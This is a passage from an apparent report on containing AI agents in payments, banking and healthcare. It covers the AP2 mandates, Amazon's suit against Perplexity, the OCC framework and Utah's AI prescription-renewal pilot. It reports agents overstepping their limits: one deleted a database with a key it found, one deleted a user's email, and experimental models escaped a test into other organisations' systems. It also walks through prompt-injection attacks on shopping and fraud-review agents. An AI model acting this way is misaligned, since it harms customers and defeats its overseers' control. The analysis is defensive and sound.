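The signature can come from the customer or from the company that provides the agent. A customer signs with a digital credential from a bank or another issuer. If the company signs, it obtains the customer's consent and uses its own key. The shop then has to trust the company, which must keep the key where the agent can't use it without the customer's approval. PocketOS lost its database because an agent found a key it was never meant to use.

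### What the agent can change and who checks it

Once the mandates are signed, the agent fills a basket. The shop returns a signed order, for example the blue shoes for $112 including delivery. The agent's software signs a final pair of mandates for that order and attaches the customer's originals. The wallet checks the payment mandates and releases a payment token, a substitute for the card number that works only for this order. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop, which makes its own checks and takes the payment.

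The agent was free to choose the red or blue pair, when to buy, and any price up to the limit. The shop should have rejected the order if the agent had put a jacket in the basket, and the wallet should have withheld the token if the total had been $135.

| Question | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| Are these products on the customer's list? | The shop |
| Is this one of the shops the customer allowed? | The shop and the wallet |
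| Is the total within the limit? | The wallet, and the card network if it takes part |
| Does the token belong to this order? | The shop's payment processor |
| Is the card valid, and does the payment look normal? | The bank that issued the card |

The card's issuer has a limited role. AP2 requires the wallet and any participating network to check the payment mandate, but sharing it with the issuer is optional. The mandate gives the amount and the shop's name, but not the goods. The issuer may also receive a signal that an agent placed the order, and it can ask the customer to confirm in the bank's app.

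The shop doesn't need to know the customer's price limit, and if it knew, it could raise its price to $119.99. However, AP2 lets a shop act as its own payment processor, and the processor receives the payment mandate.

The design is weakest at preventing an agent from using a mandate twice. Suppose the customer sets a $120 limit and allows five shops, and a misled agent orders a $112 pair from each. Every shop sees a valid order for one pair and doesn't know about the others, so the customer pays $560. AP2 forbids the agent to present the mandate again unless the first attempt was rejected, but this relies on the agent, which the protocol is supposed to restrain. The documentation suggests keeping the agent's key in ordinary code that checks each order before signing, which would help. The wallet could also catch the duplicates because it receives every token request. AP2 allows it to reject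 them but doesn't require it to, and if the wallet doesn't keep count, the $120 limit applies to each purchase separately.

### What a signed authorisation can't prove

AP2's security rules assume that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treat every agent as a potential attacker. They are meant to limit what a deceived agent can spend, but they don't protect the quality of its choices. For example, a web page could contain hidden text saying that the blue shoes have a dangerous fault. The agent would then buy the red ones for $119, and every check would pass because the customer had approved the red pair too.

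An attacker can do more by misleading the agent before the customer signs, because the agent drafts the terms. The agent could then list an overpriced pair, or a fraudulent shop with a respectable name. Each product in the mandate has an ID and a title, but the shop's check compares only the IDs, so a misled agent could put the title of a good pair beside the ID of a poor one. The customer would approve the good pair and the shop would send the poor one, unless the approval screen used the ID to look up the product.

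The signature shows that someone with access to the customer's device or account approved certain terms, but not that they read the terms carefully. A customer can easily check an order for two pairs of shoes, but a weekly grocery order might have 40 lines.

The standard limits don't cover other things a buyer cares about, such as the delivery date or the right to return the shoes, but developers can define new limits. A shop that doesn't recognise a limit must treat it as failed, which protects the customer but will also stop some legitimate purchases until shops update their software.

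The mandates are most useful in a dispute over a purchase. If a customer denies ordering the shoes, the shop can produce the signed list and the matching order. If the shop sent a jacket instead, the same documents support the customer. AP2 describes the mandates as evidence that card networks can use when they set their own rules, but it doesn't decide who pays.

### Visa's and Mastercard's tokens

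Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay, both announced in April 2025, give an agent a token in place of the card number, as phone wallets already do. The network ties the token to that agent, which makes a stolen token harder to use elsewhere, and the customer can cancel it without replacing the card. Visa's announcement describes spending limits and conditions that the customer sets, while Mastercard's focuses more on registering and verifying agents before they can pay. Visa followed in October 2025 with its Trusted Agent Protocol, in which agents sign their requests to a shop's website so that the shop can tell approved agents from other bots.

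A token's $120 limit applies no matter what the agent decides, as does the cap on the shop's refund key. But an ordinary card payment gives the network the amount and the shop, and usually not the products, so a spending limit alone can't distinguish shoes from a jacket at the same shop. AP2's checkout mandate does cover the products, provided the shop has adopted the protocol. A token requires less of the shop because it uses the existing card system.

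PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, the card industry's technical standards body, is developing a way for shops, card issuers and networks to find out what a customer authorised, which they don't routinely share. EMVCo has released its framework as a draft for comment. Mastercard has its own format, Verifiable Intent, for a signed record of the customer's wishes. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that a FIDO working group is drawing on both Verifiable Intent and AP2. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance to start work on interoperable standards for agentic commerce*. The schemes may therefore become parts of one system rather than competitors.

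None of them has much of a public record yet. PYMNTS's *2025* (2025) reports that Visa had completed controlled purchases by agents, but this demonstration isn't evidence about fraud. AP2's sample programs use mock payment companies, and its documentation describes purchases that customers fully delegate as coming in "the near future".

### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

An agent can avoid all these schemes by using the customer's own account. Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, has an assistant that can shop on Amazon while the customer is logged in. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site, according to the appeals court's opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). Amazon receives an order from a logged-in customer, with no mandate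 and no limits beyond those on the account.

Before the Comet browser's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that Perplexity declined to include a label in the browser's requests that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law.

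Amazon argues that customers can let the assistant use their passwords, but only Amazon can permit access to its computers, and it had refused. In April 2026 it called Comet "a textbook violation" of both laws (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). Perplexity argues that the assistant works for the customer and should be able to do what the customer can. It has also accused Amazon of wanting people to shop for themselves so that they see its advertisements.

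In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon and ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of password-protected parts of Amazon and to destroy the data it had obtained there. Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, suspended the order during the appeal.

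On 4 August a panel of that court cancelled it. The judges concluded that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity "accesses" Amazon's computers, because the customer does so with the assistant's help. If the customer is the one accessing them, Amazon's refusal to admit Perplexity matters much less. The panel also found that the public interest favoured Perplexity, writing that a ban "would impair consumer choice". WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no other federal appeal court had yet ruled on how this law applies to agents.

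Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless". The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). No later ruling seems to have appeared by early December, so Comet's assistant may keep shopping on Amazon for now. No court has decided the suit itself.

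Retail Insight Network reports that the panel limited its ruling to the facts presented so far and left open whether agents might create liability under other laws. A court might rule differently on an agent that worked more independently than Comet's, without a customer directing it. The decision denies Amazon a court order but doesn't oblige it to admit agents, and Amazon can still try to detect and block the assistant.

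Letting an agent use a customer's login is poor containment, even if it is lawful. An Amazon login gives access to stored cards, addresses and past orders, none of which an agent could reach with a token limited to a single order. But a customer can only use such a token where the shop accepts it, and a shop that doesn't want to deal with outside agents has little reason to accept it.

### Why US banks are blocking outside agents

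Banks have gone further than Amazon in restricting agents, and their customers have more at stake. In October 2026 Citigroup said it doesn't let third-party agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions in them. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports similar limits at Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase. Morgan Stanley and the brokerage Charles Schwab also block third-party agents, according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026).

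The banks' stated reasons are security and liability. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, called outside agents "just too risky" for clients and the bank. Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and will keep its restrictions until it has worked out who is liable for a payment an agent authorises. Some customers have given agents their login and password, so the bank can't easily tell the agent from the customer.

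There is little evidence of actual harm. Dunya News cites an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that some agents had attempted actions their users didn't appear to have requested. A source at Morgan Stanley knew of no such cases there. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, gets a daily count of blocked agents and described the number as "not many".

The banks also have a financial motive. The average US checking account pays 0.1% interest, while other accounts pay between 3.3% and 5%. A customer with $10,000 in a typical checking account earns $10 a year and could earn at least $330 elsewhere. Most people never get round to moving the money, but an agent could do it automatically. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, that paying 3% on deposits that now earn nothing would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year, close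 to half their combined earnings. The economist also warned that losing these cheap deposits could affect the lending they fund.

A bank may restrict agents both for safety and to keep deposits on which it pays little interest. A bank concerned only with safety could let an agent move money between a customer's own accounts, with a daily limit and a delay. That would contain a theft fairly well, but it would also allow the transfers that reduce those deposits.

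Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US law, entitles consumers to their financial account information in electronic form. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule requiring banks to share this information for free with companies the customer authorises. Banking groups sued, the bureau decided to rewrite the rule, and in October 2025 a federal court stopped it from enforcing the 2024 version in the meantime.

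The law covers information, so even a generous reading wouldn't clearly entitle an agent to make payments. Citi applies the same limit, letting customers grant read-only access through certain approved data-sharing companies. An agent with that access can tell a customer how much interest they are missing but can't move the money. This limit is sensible because a misled agent could leak the data but couldn't empty the account. However, the bank chooses which companies qualify, and it may have an interest in excluding those that would tell customers about the missed interest.

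Albu also reports that regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, and that officials think the law may need to clarify how customers authorise agents and who is liable.

### Who bears the loss

Regulation E, the main US rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, covers debit cards and most bank transfers. It treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the customer started it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit from it. The bank bears the cost beyond the customer's share, which is at most $50 if the customer reports a lost or stolen card or password within two business days of discovering the loss or theft. The limit rises to $500 for later reports, and customers can lose more if they don't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it.

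These protections shrink when a customer gives someone a card or password, because that person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank that the permission has ended. The official commentary on the rule applies this even to someone who exceeds their instructions. A customer who lends a relative a debit card to withdraw $50 is liable for the full amount if the relative withdraws $500.

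If a court treated agents the same way, a customer who gave one a bank password and told it to spend no more than $120 would bear the loss if it spent $900. Only a limit enforced by the wallet or the bank would prevent the loss.

| What happens | Who would probably bear the loss |
|---|---|
| The agent misreads a request and sends $900 to the wrong person | The customer, unless the recipient returns it |
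| The agent keeps paying after the customer has told the bank to stop accepting its transfers | The bank |
| A thief steals the password from the agent's provider and uses it | The bank, apart from the customer's capped share |
| A stranger's planted text makes the agent send money | Unsettled |

A banking source told Dunya News that transactions can't count as unauthorised if the customer shared the credentials. That fits the top row but is too broad as a general rule, because shared credentials can also be used after the customer has withdrawn permission, or by a thief the customer never gave them to.

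Regulation E's wording also predates agents. It refers to a "person", meaning a human being or an organisation, and an agent is neither. A bank could argue that the customer made the transfer using the agent as a tool, much as the Ninth Circuit reasoned about Comet under a different law, or that the customer gave the password to the company behind the agent. The customer loses under either argument when the agent simply makes a mistake.

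Transfers caused by planted text are harder to classify. The customer can point out that a stranger caused the transfer and had no authority to do so. The commentary already treats a transfer as unauthorised when a thief obtained the card or password by fraud, and the bureau has applied this to customers whom a caller tricked into reading out a security code. But a stranger who plants text gets the agent to use the password and never obtains it. The bank could compare this to a fraudster persuading a customer to send the money personally, a loss that Regulation E generally leaves with the customer. No court seems to have chosen between these readings.

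A separate regulation limits a customer's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50. Here too, a customer who willingly gave an agent the card may struggle to call its purchases unauthorised. But the customer can dispute a charge for shoes that never arrived or weren't the ones ordered, which makes a credit card safer than a bank password for an agent that shops. Neither regulation compensates a customer for disliking the shoes the agent chose.

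Customers who want to end an agent's access should tell the bank and change the password. The notice shifts liability for later transfers, but if the agent logs in as the customer, the bank may not be able to tell which transfers the agent made.

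## Banking: limits on a bank's own agents

A bank issues the credentials for its own agents and can log what they do, whereas it may not recognise a customer's agent. In November 2026 several large and mid-sized US banks were tightening control over their own agents, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026). They were reacting to incidents in which experimental OpenAI models got out of a test and gained access to systems at other organisations, including the AI model host Hugging Face.

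Banks also have a stronger reason to contain their own agents. *Banks Are Getting Scared of AI Agents, Including Their Own* (Gil, 2026) reports that Wells Fargo's new customer agreement treats payments by a customer's agent as authorised by the customer, even if the agent exceeded its instructions, unless the law provides otherwise. But when a bank's own agent sends money to the wrong account, the bank usually can't pass the loss on to anyone.

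Reuters does not name the banks or its sources. Four people told Reuters that banks were limiting what agents can access, but other details come from only one or two people, and a detail from one person may describe a single bank. The report is good evidence that some banks are limiting their agents, but only weak evidence of how many have adopted any particular limit.

### Six limits and the failures they address

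One source described a limit on how long an agent can run. An agent that makes a wrong payment every ten seconds makes 360 in an hour and 8,640 in a day, so stopping it after an hour prevents most of a day's damage. Starting a new session also reloads the operator's instructions, which an agent can lose in a long session, as seems to have happened when one deleted Summer Yue's email. But an agent can make a single large payment in seconds, so the bank also needs to limit how much money it can send.

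The same source said that banks keep passwords and records out of agents' reach. The PocketOS agent deleted a database with a key it found in an unrelated file, and a bank's shared folders may contain many such keys. If separate software holds the password and adds it to each permitted request, the agent can use the payment system without reading the password, though it can still request the wrong payment. Keeping records away from an agent limits what it can leak, but an agent that can't see a customer's earlier payments may not notice that it is about to repeat one.

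One limit on access is to separate agents from critical systems. Suppose an agent answers staff questions using a copy of the accounts made overnight. Nothing it does to the copy can corrupt the ledger, the bank's record of how much each customer has. But the copy leaves out payments made that morning, so the agent may give staff an out-of-date balance.

Giving agents their own, narrower credentials reduces the risk of letting them use an employee's access. An agent that logs in as a payments clerk can do everything the clerk can, and its actions are logged under the clerk's name. If the agent has its own account, the bank can give it fewer permissions and switch it off without locking out the clerk. Two of Reuters' sources said banks were bringing agents into the systems that already manage staff access. These systems can also find and close accounts that nobody needs any more, like the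 one from an abandoned prototype that let an attacker into Klue. Gil says banks are also exploring ways to detect an agent that has started using an employee's credentials.

Two sources said banks were isolating their test environments from their live systems. PocketOS also had a separate test environment, but the separation didn't help because one token worked in both. A bank therefore has to make sure its live system rejects every test credential, which it can check by trying each one there.

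The remaining measure is a plan for working without the agent. Banks are reviewing "kill switches" that would disconnect a faulty agent, but a manager may hesitate to use one if nobody remembers how to do the agent's work. If the bank stops an agent halfway through 2,000 salary payments, staff need a reliable list of the payments that went out, or they may pay some people twice and others not at all. The switch should cancel the agent's credentials, because the agent might ignore a message telling it to stop.

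### How widely banks use agents

These limits matter less if banks use few agents. Gil writes that banks have started to use agents in wealth management, payments and other work. But Alexander and Xiao advise readers in *An agentic bank?* (2026) to take claims of AI adoption "with a pinch of salt", because the industry has no clear definition of adoption and no good way to measure the return on investment.

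The number of agents a bank reports depends heavily on how it defines an agent. One bank might count every program that uses a language model to fill in a form, while another counts only software that chooses its own next steps. If each announces 500 agents, the numbers aren't comparable. A bank also has a reason to use the broad definition with investors and the narrow one with regulators.

Evidence from earlier in the year supports some scepticism. Finance made up at most a few percent of the tool calls in Anthropic's February sample, although banks may use other providers. One of Reuters' sources said the Hugging Face incident had made banks more hesitant to adopt the newest models. We can therefore infer little about containment from the lack of a well-known disaster caused by a bank's own agent, since banks may have given few agents the power to cause one.

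More useful figures than the number of agents would be the number whose credentials let them change a live system and the number of changes they make each day without a person's approval. A bank that used agents only to draft documents would report zero for both.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. On 4 November 2026 it gave its examiners, the staff who inspect banks, a framework for evaluating AI. It published the framework with Bulletin 2026-54, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026).

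The OCC (2026) follows an executive order in using "super intelligence" for the technologies that federal law calls artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term therefore includes a chatbot that summarises documents. In AI research, superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than people, so the framework's title is misleading to readers who know that meaning. The OCC discloses that it prepared the framework with AI's help and that a person reviewed, edited and approved the text.

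The framework has 16 components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars. The right-hand column of this table adds an illustration for an agent that pays a bank's suppliers.

| Pillar | What it covers | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The actions the agent may take | It may pay approved invoices but not change a supplier's bank details |
| Risk | The consequences of a wrong output or action | Money reaches the wrong account and the bank can't get it back |
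| Control | Measures that prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions | A daily limit on total payments |
| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable for it | A named manager in the payments department |
| Resilience | Detecting and recovering from failures while critical work continues | Staff can make urgent payments by hand |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Auditors submit forged invoices as a test |

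According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document under the purpose pillar what an agent is for, who can use it, which systems it can access and when a person must review or suspend it. The document doesn't change what the agent's credential permits, so an examiner could learn a lot by comparing the document with those permissions. The framework supports this comparison under cybersecurity, where it suggests treating an agent's permissions and tools as part of what an attacker could exploit.

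### Rating three agents

The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. The OCC suggests basing the classification on the potential consequences, the transfer of agency (how much of the decision the bank hands to the software) and the degree of human oversight, with less weight on how advanced the technology is. It says, for example, that a simple agent that follows fixed rules and can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

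The ratings below apply those three criteria to invented agents. They are a judgement made for this comparison, not the OCC's own classifications.

| Agent | Consequences of an error | What the bank hands over | Human oversight | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises policy documents | An employee follows a wrong summary | The choice of what to include | The employee can read the original | Low |
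| Sorts fraud alerts | Real fraud continues | The order of review, or the decision to close an alert | Staff see the alerts it leaves open | Medium if it only sets the order, high if it can close alerts |
| Releases payments | Money leaves the bank | The decision to pay | Depends on the approval rules | High |

The summarising agent deserves its low rating only while its credential is limited to reading policy documents and employees treat the summary as a guide. If loan officers stop opening the originals, the same software could do more serious harm, because an exception missing from the summary could lead them to refuse the same kind of applicant for months. The framework lets a bank reassess a use whenever it changes materially, but a gradual change in employees' habits is harder to notice than a new tool and probably won't trigger a reassessment.

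The fraud agent's errors are easy to miss. Suppose a bank gets 10,000 alerts a day, of which 100 are real fraud, and the agent closes 9,000 of them, including two real ones. It has left 98% of the fraud open for review. If staff recheck a random 90 of the closed alerts each day, they will find a missed fraud about once every 50 days, and the agent will have closed around 100 real cases by then. Checking more of the large transactions would find the expensive mistakes sooner. Monitoring this agent's average performance is therefore not enough, and Morrison Foerster notes that monitoring under the framework may also cover rare events that could cause material harm.

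Outsiders can also send text to the fraud agent, because the person making a payment usually writes its reference. A fraudster could put a prompt injection there. If the injection works, an agent that only sets the order of review can delay discovery of the fraud, while one that closes alerts can prevent discovery altogether. This is the main reason the agent that closes alerts has a higher rating.

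For the payment agent, the choice of human oversight matters most. The framework distinguishes a "human in the loop", who approves an action before it happens, from a "human on the loop", who monitors the agent and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. A bank usually can't take back a completed wire transfer without the recipient's agreement. A person who only watches payments go out therefore has the authority to intervene but not the practical ability, unless the bank holds each payment long enough for them to stop it.

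Having staff approve every payment takes too many people. At one minute each, 5,000 payments a day would take 83 hours, which is more than ten people can do in a working day. If staff approve only payments above $50,000, and 2% are that large, the work takes less than two hours. But a fraudster who knew the threshold could ask for five payments of $40,000 instead of one of $200,000, so the bank also needs a daily cap on the total sent to each recipient.

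A bank might also give the payment agent a lower rating because a clerk approves every payment, then use that rating to justify weaker controls elsewhere. It would then depend heavily on the clerk, who may miss bad payments just as Anthropic's paid testers missed dangerous commands. It is safer to rate the agent as if nobody reviewed its work and then count the clerk as one of the controls.

### Guidance without requirements

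The framework sets no new requirements for banks. Morrison Foerster states that it creates no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) adds that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. The framework also uses non-binding language, stating that a bank's controls "could" increase with the consequences of failure and that riskier uses "may" need stronger controls.

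The OCC's main guidance on models, the statistical tools that banks use for decisions such as lending, doesn't cover agents either. The OCC (2026) updated that guidance on 17 April in coordination with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. The OCC left out generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", as quoted in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. Examiners can use the November framework to look at agents, but it doesn't require banks to limit them. Existing laws on payments, privacy and lending still apply to whatever an agent does.

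Examiners may also find it harder to object to weak limits on a bank's agents. New standards direct examiners towards material financial risks rather than process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators to scrap such policies because they could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

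The regulators have a point, since a bank can keep perfect records of an agent and still give it a credential that permits too much. But an excessive permission can look like a paperwork problem until an agent uses it. PocketOS's token had caused no loss before April, and an examiner who had to show a material financial risk might have struggled to object to it. Much depends on whether examiners may treat a credential's permissions as a financial risk before any money is lost.

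Regulators can still influence banks by asking questions, because a bank that expects a question has a reason to prepare an answer. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, report that three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, had been asking banks about advanced AI, and in particular whether banks can control increasingly autonomous systems. These details also come from unnamed sources.

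European supervisors seem more concerned with recovery after a failure. Anand and colleagues report that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. The Bank of England can rely on binding rules that, since March 2025, have required UK banks to show they can keep disruption to each important service, such as payments, within a limit they set in advance, even in severe but plausible conditions.

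Those rules aren't specific to AI, but they are directly relevant to agents. If a bank can tolerate eight hours without payments and switches off its payment agent at nine in the morning, it needs another way to make payments by five in the afternoon. This gives the bank a strong reason to keep staff who know the work. But having a backup doesn't stop the agent from paying the wrong people before anyone switches it off. The purpose and control pillars of the OCC's framework cover that problem too, but leave the bank to decide what to do about it.

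### Separation of duties and dual approval

Banks had ways to limit a single employee's mistakes or dishonesty long before they had agents. Separation of duties divides a task so that nobody can complete it alone. For example, one employee adds a supplier's bank details, another prepares the payment, and a third compares the bank's records with the payments sent. An employee who invents a supplier therefore can't pay it. Under dual approval, two people must approve the same action, such as a payment above a certain size.

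Separation of duties carries over well to agents because credentials can enforce it. The agent that reads invoices gets a credential that can prepare a payment but not release it, so text planted in an invoice can at worst produce a bad draft payment. An agent that handles every stage is cheaper to build, but a single successful deception can get it to send money out of the bank. The separation fails if one agent can find another's credential, which is another reason to keep passwords where agents can't reach them.

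Dual approval is harder to transfer, because it works only if the second approver notices what the first one missed. Human approvers sometimes make the same mistake. In August 2020 Citibank meant to pay about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent them nearly $900 million of its own money. Three people prepared and approved the payment, and a federal court found that all three had misunderstood the same settings in the loan software. Some lenders refused to return the money, and Citibank didn't win in court until 2022.

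### Two agents built on the same model

The OCC suggests more independent validation for uses with higher consequences. This raises the question of whether one agent can independently check another. Suppose a bank has one agent that prepares payments from invoices and another, built on the same model, that approves them. The bank tests each separately with the same 1,000 forged invoices, and each accepts 100.

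If the preparing and approving agents make unrelated mistakes, the approving agent will catch 90 of the 100 forgeries that fooled the preparing agent. If they make exactly the same mistakes, it will catch none. In general, if each agent accepts a share p of the forgeries and the correlation between their mistakes is r, the share that gets past both is p² + r·p(1 − p).

| Correlation between the agents' mistakes | Forgeries that get past both, out of 1,000 |
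|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 1 | 100 |

Even a correlation of 0.2 between the two agents' errors nearly triples the number of forgeries that get past both. The agents' separate scores are 90% in every row, so the bank can detect this only by counting the forgeries that both miss.

The correlation is probably high, because two copies of a model have learned the same things and have the same gaps, so wording that deceives one will often deceive the other. For example, Anthropic's shop agent and its supervisor were both ready to sign the onion contract. A checking agent should also receive the original documents and not the other agent's arguments, since the supervisor at The Wall Street Journal accepted forged minutes after a discussion with the shop agent.

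A second agent on the same model may still catch a random slip, such as a wrong digit in an account number. Review by software isn't necessarily worse than review by a person, since Anthropic's automated classifier caught far more dangerous commands than the human testers did. But that classifier's only task was to find dangerous actions, whereas an approving agent with the same instructions as the preparing agent is likely to read an invoice the same way.

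A bank shouldn't count two agents that run on the same model as two approvers unless a test like this one shows that few forgeries fool both. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of forgery tested, and a fraudster will look for others. Using a different model for the approving agent should help, but models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and both agents would still read the same forged invoice.

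A check is more independent if it uses information from a different source. An ordinary program can compare the account number on the invoice with the one the bank has on file for that supplier, and hold the payment if they differ. An employee then phones the supplier on a number already on file, since a forger would put their own number on the invoice. This delays payment to every supplier that really has changed banks. It also doesn't catch a real supplier billing for goods that never arrived. To catch that, the bank needs a delivery record that neither the supplier nor the agents can edit.

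## Healthcare: prescription renewals in Utah

Software that renews prescriptions in Utah can check which drugs a patient has recently had, but it gets most of its information about the patient's health from the patient. A bank, by contrast, can check an invoice against a delivery record that the supplier didn't write. If the software renews a drug that the patient should have stopped taking, the patient suffers any harm, and compensation can't reverse an injury such as a serious bleed.

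Doctronic, a health technology company, uses its AI to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs in a pilot that Utah announced on 6 January 2026. Normally, only licensed professionals may authorise a renewal, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can adjust how a rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

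Refusing or delaying a renewal can also do harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of this problem to difficulty getting the prescription. That share includes people who can't afford the drug, so faster renewals could prevent only some of these deaths.

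### From the identity check to the pharmacy

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in the title. It includes Doctronic's proposal, which describes each step of a renewal.

Suppose a patient has run out of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. She opens an account, proves her identity through an outside verification company, and photographs the old label or bottle. The software reads the drug and dose from the photograph and checks that the name matches hers. It then queries Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor licensed in Utah.

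The AI next asks what she takes the drug for, whether it is working and whether she has noticed side effects. It also asks about her other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests she should have had. It compares her answers with clinical guidelines, then recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or refers her to a doctor. An approved renewal goes to her chosen pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI system, and the pharmacist can send it back to a Doctronic doctor. She can ask for a doctor at any point. A renewal costs $4, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore.

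The system may not:

- start a new prescription
- renew a controlled drug, such as an opioid painkiller
- change the dose or any other part of the treatment
- renew a drug that isn't on the agreed list
- keep renewing indefinitely without the patient seeing a clinician.

The list in the agreement has 192 entries, from vitamin E and melatonin to apixaban, which prevents blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding. Ordinary code could enforce most of these limits by comparing the drug and dose with the list and the previous prescription. The state says "hard stops" block controlled drugs, but the agreement doesn't specify whether code or the model enforces the other limits.

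These limits prevent a good deal of harm, but they still allow the most likely serious mistake, which is renewing a permitted drug at the usual dose for someone whose kidneys have begun to fail. No restriction on which drugs the AI may renew would prevent that, so the pilot relies on doctors to review its decisions.

### Three phases of physician review

The agreement reduces the review in stages.

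| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of cases referred to doctors |

Published accounts differ on the first two phases. Dinsmore states that doctors must review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, then a sample of about 10%. Fierce Healthcare also gives 10% for phase two. Healthesystems describes 250 patients in total, followed by 1,000 patients, with doctors reviewing each of their renewals afterwards.

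The agreement supports Healthesystems' account. It refers twice to the first 250 patients, without mentioning drug classes, and requires review of "every" decision in phase two. The list has nine classes, so 250 renewals in each would make 2,250. The office's director can amend the proposal in writing, but no published amendment seems to change these numbers. The agreement counts patients rather than renewals, so phase one can cover more than 250 renewals if some patients take several drugs. Pavelle says many return for a second or third.

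The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety, as well as reach 250 patients, before phase one ends. The agreement lists what to measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no passing threshold, so it is hard to tell what result would keep the pilot in phase one. The state could still set a threshold before deciding whether to end phase one, which would be more convincing than choosing one after seeing the results.

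The change from phase one to phase two matters more than the difference in numbers, because only in phase one can a doctor stop a bad renewal from reaching the pharmacy. In phase two, the patient may already have the tablets when the doctor finds the mistake. For most drugs on the list, a day's delay would do little harm, since the patient was already taking them and the doctor can phone to tell the patient to stop. A month's delay might do a good deal more. In its letter, the state promises review "soon after" each prescription, but the agreement sets no deadline.

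In phase three, doctors never see most renewals. Suppose the system handles 1,000 a month and makes a serious mistake in one of every 500. That is two mistakes a month. Reviewing a random 10% of renewals would find one about every five months, and reviewing 5% would find one about every ten. Pharmacists and patients might notice some of the others, but a patient who feels well has little reason to question a familiar prescription.

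### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. The first doctor to review the recommended renewals agreed with 91% of them. A second doctor reviewed the disputed cases, and at least one of the two doctors considered renewal appropriate in 97% of all recommended renewals.

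Applied to 1,000 requests, a round number chosen for illustration, the percentages work out as follows.

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
| First doctor wanted more information, but the second accepted renewal | 43 |
| Neither doctor accepted renewal on the information available | 22 |
| AI referred the case and the doctor agreed with the referral | 193 |
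| AI referred the case and the doctor found it overly cautious | 87 |

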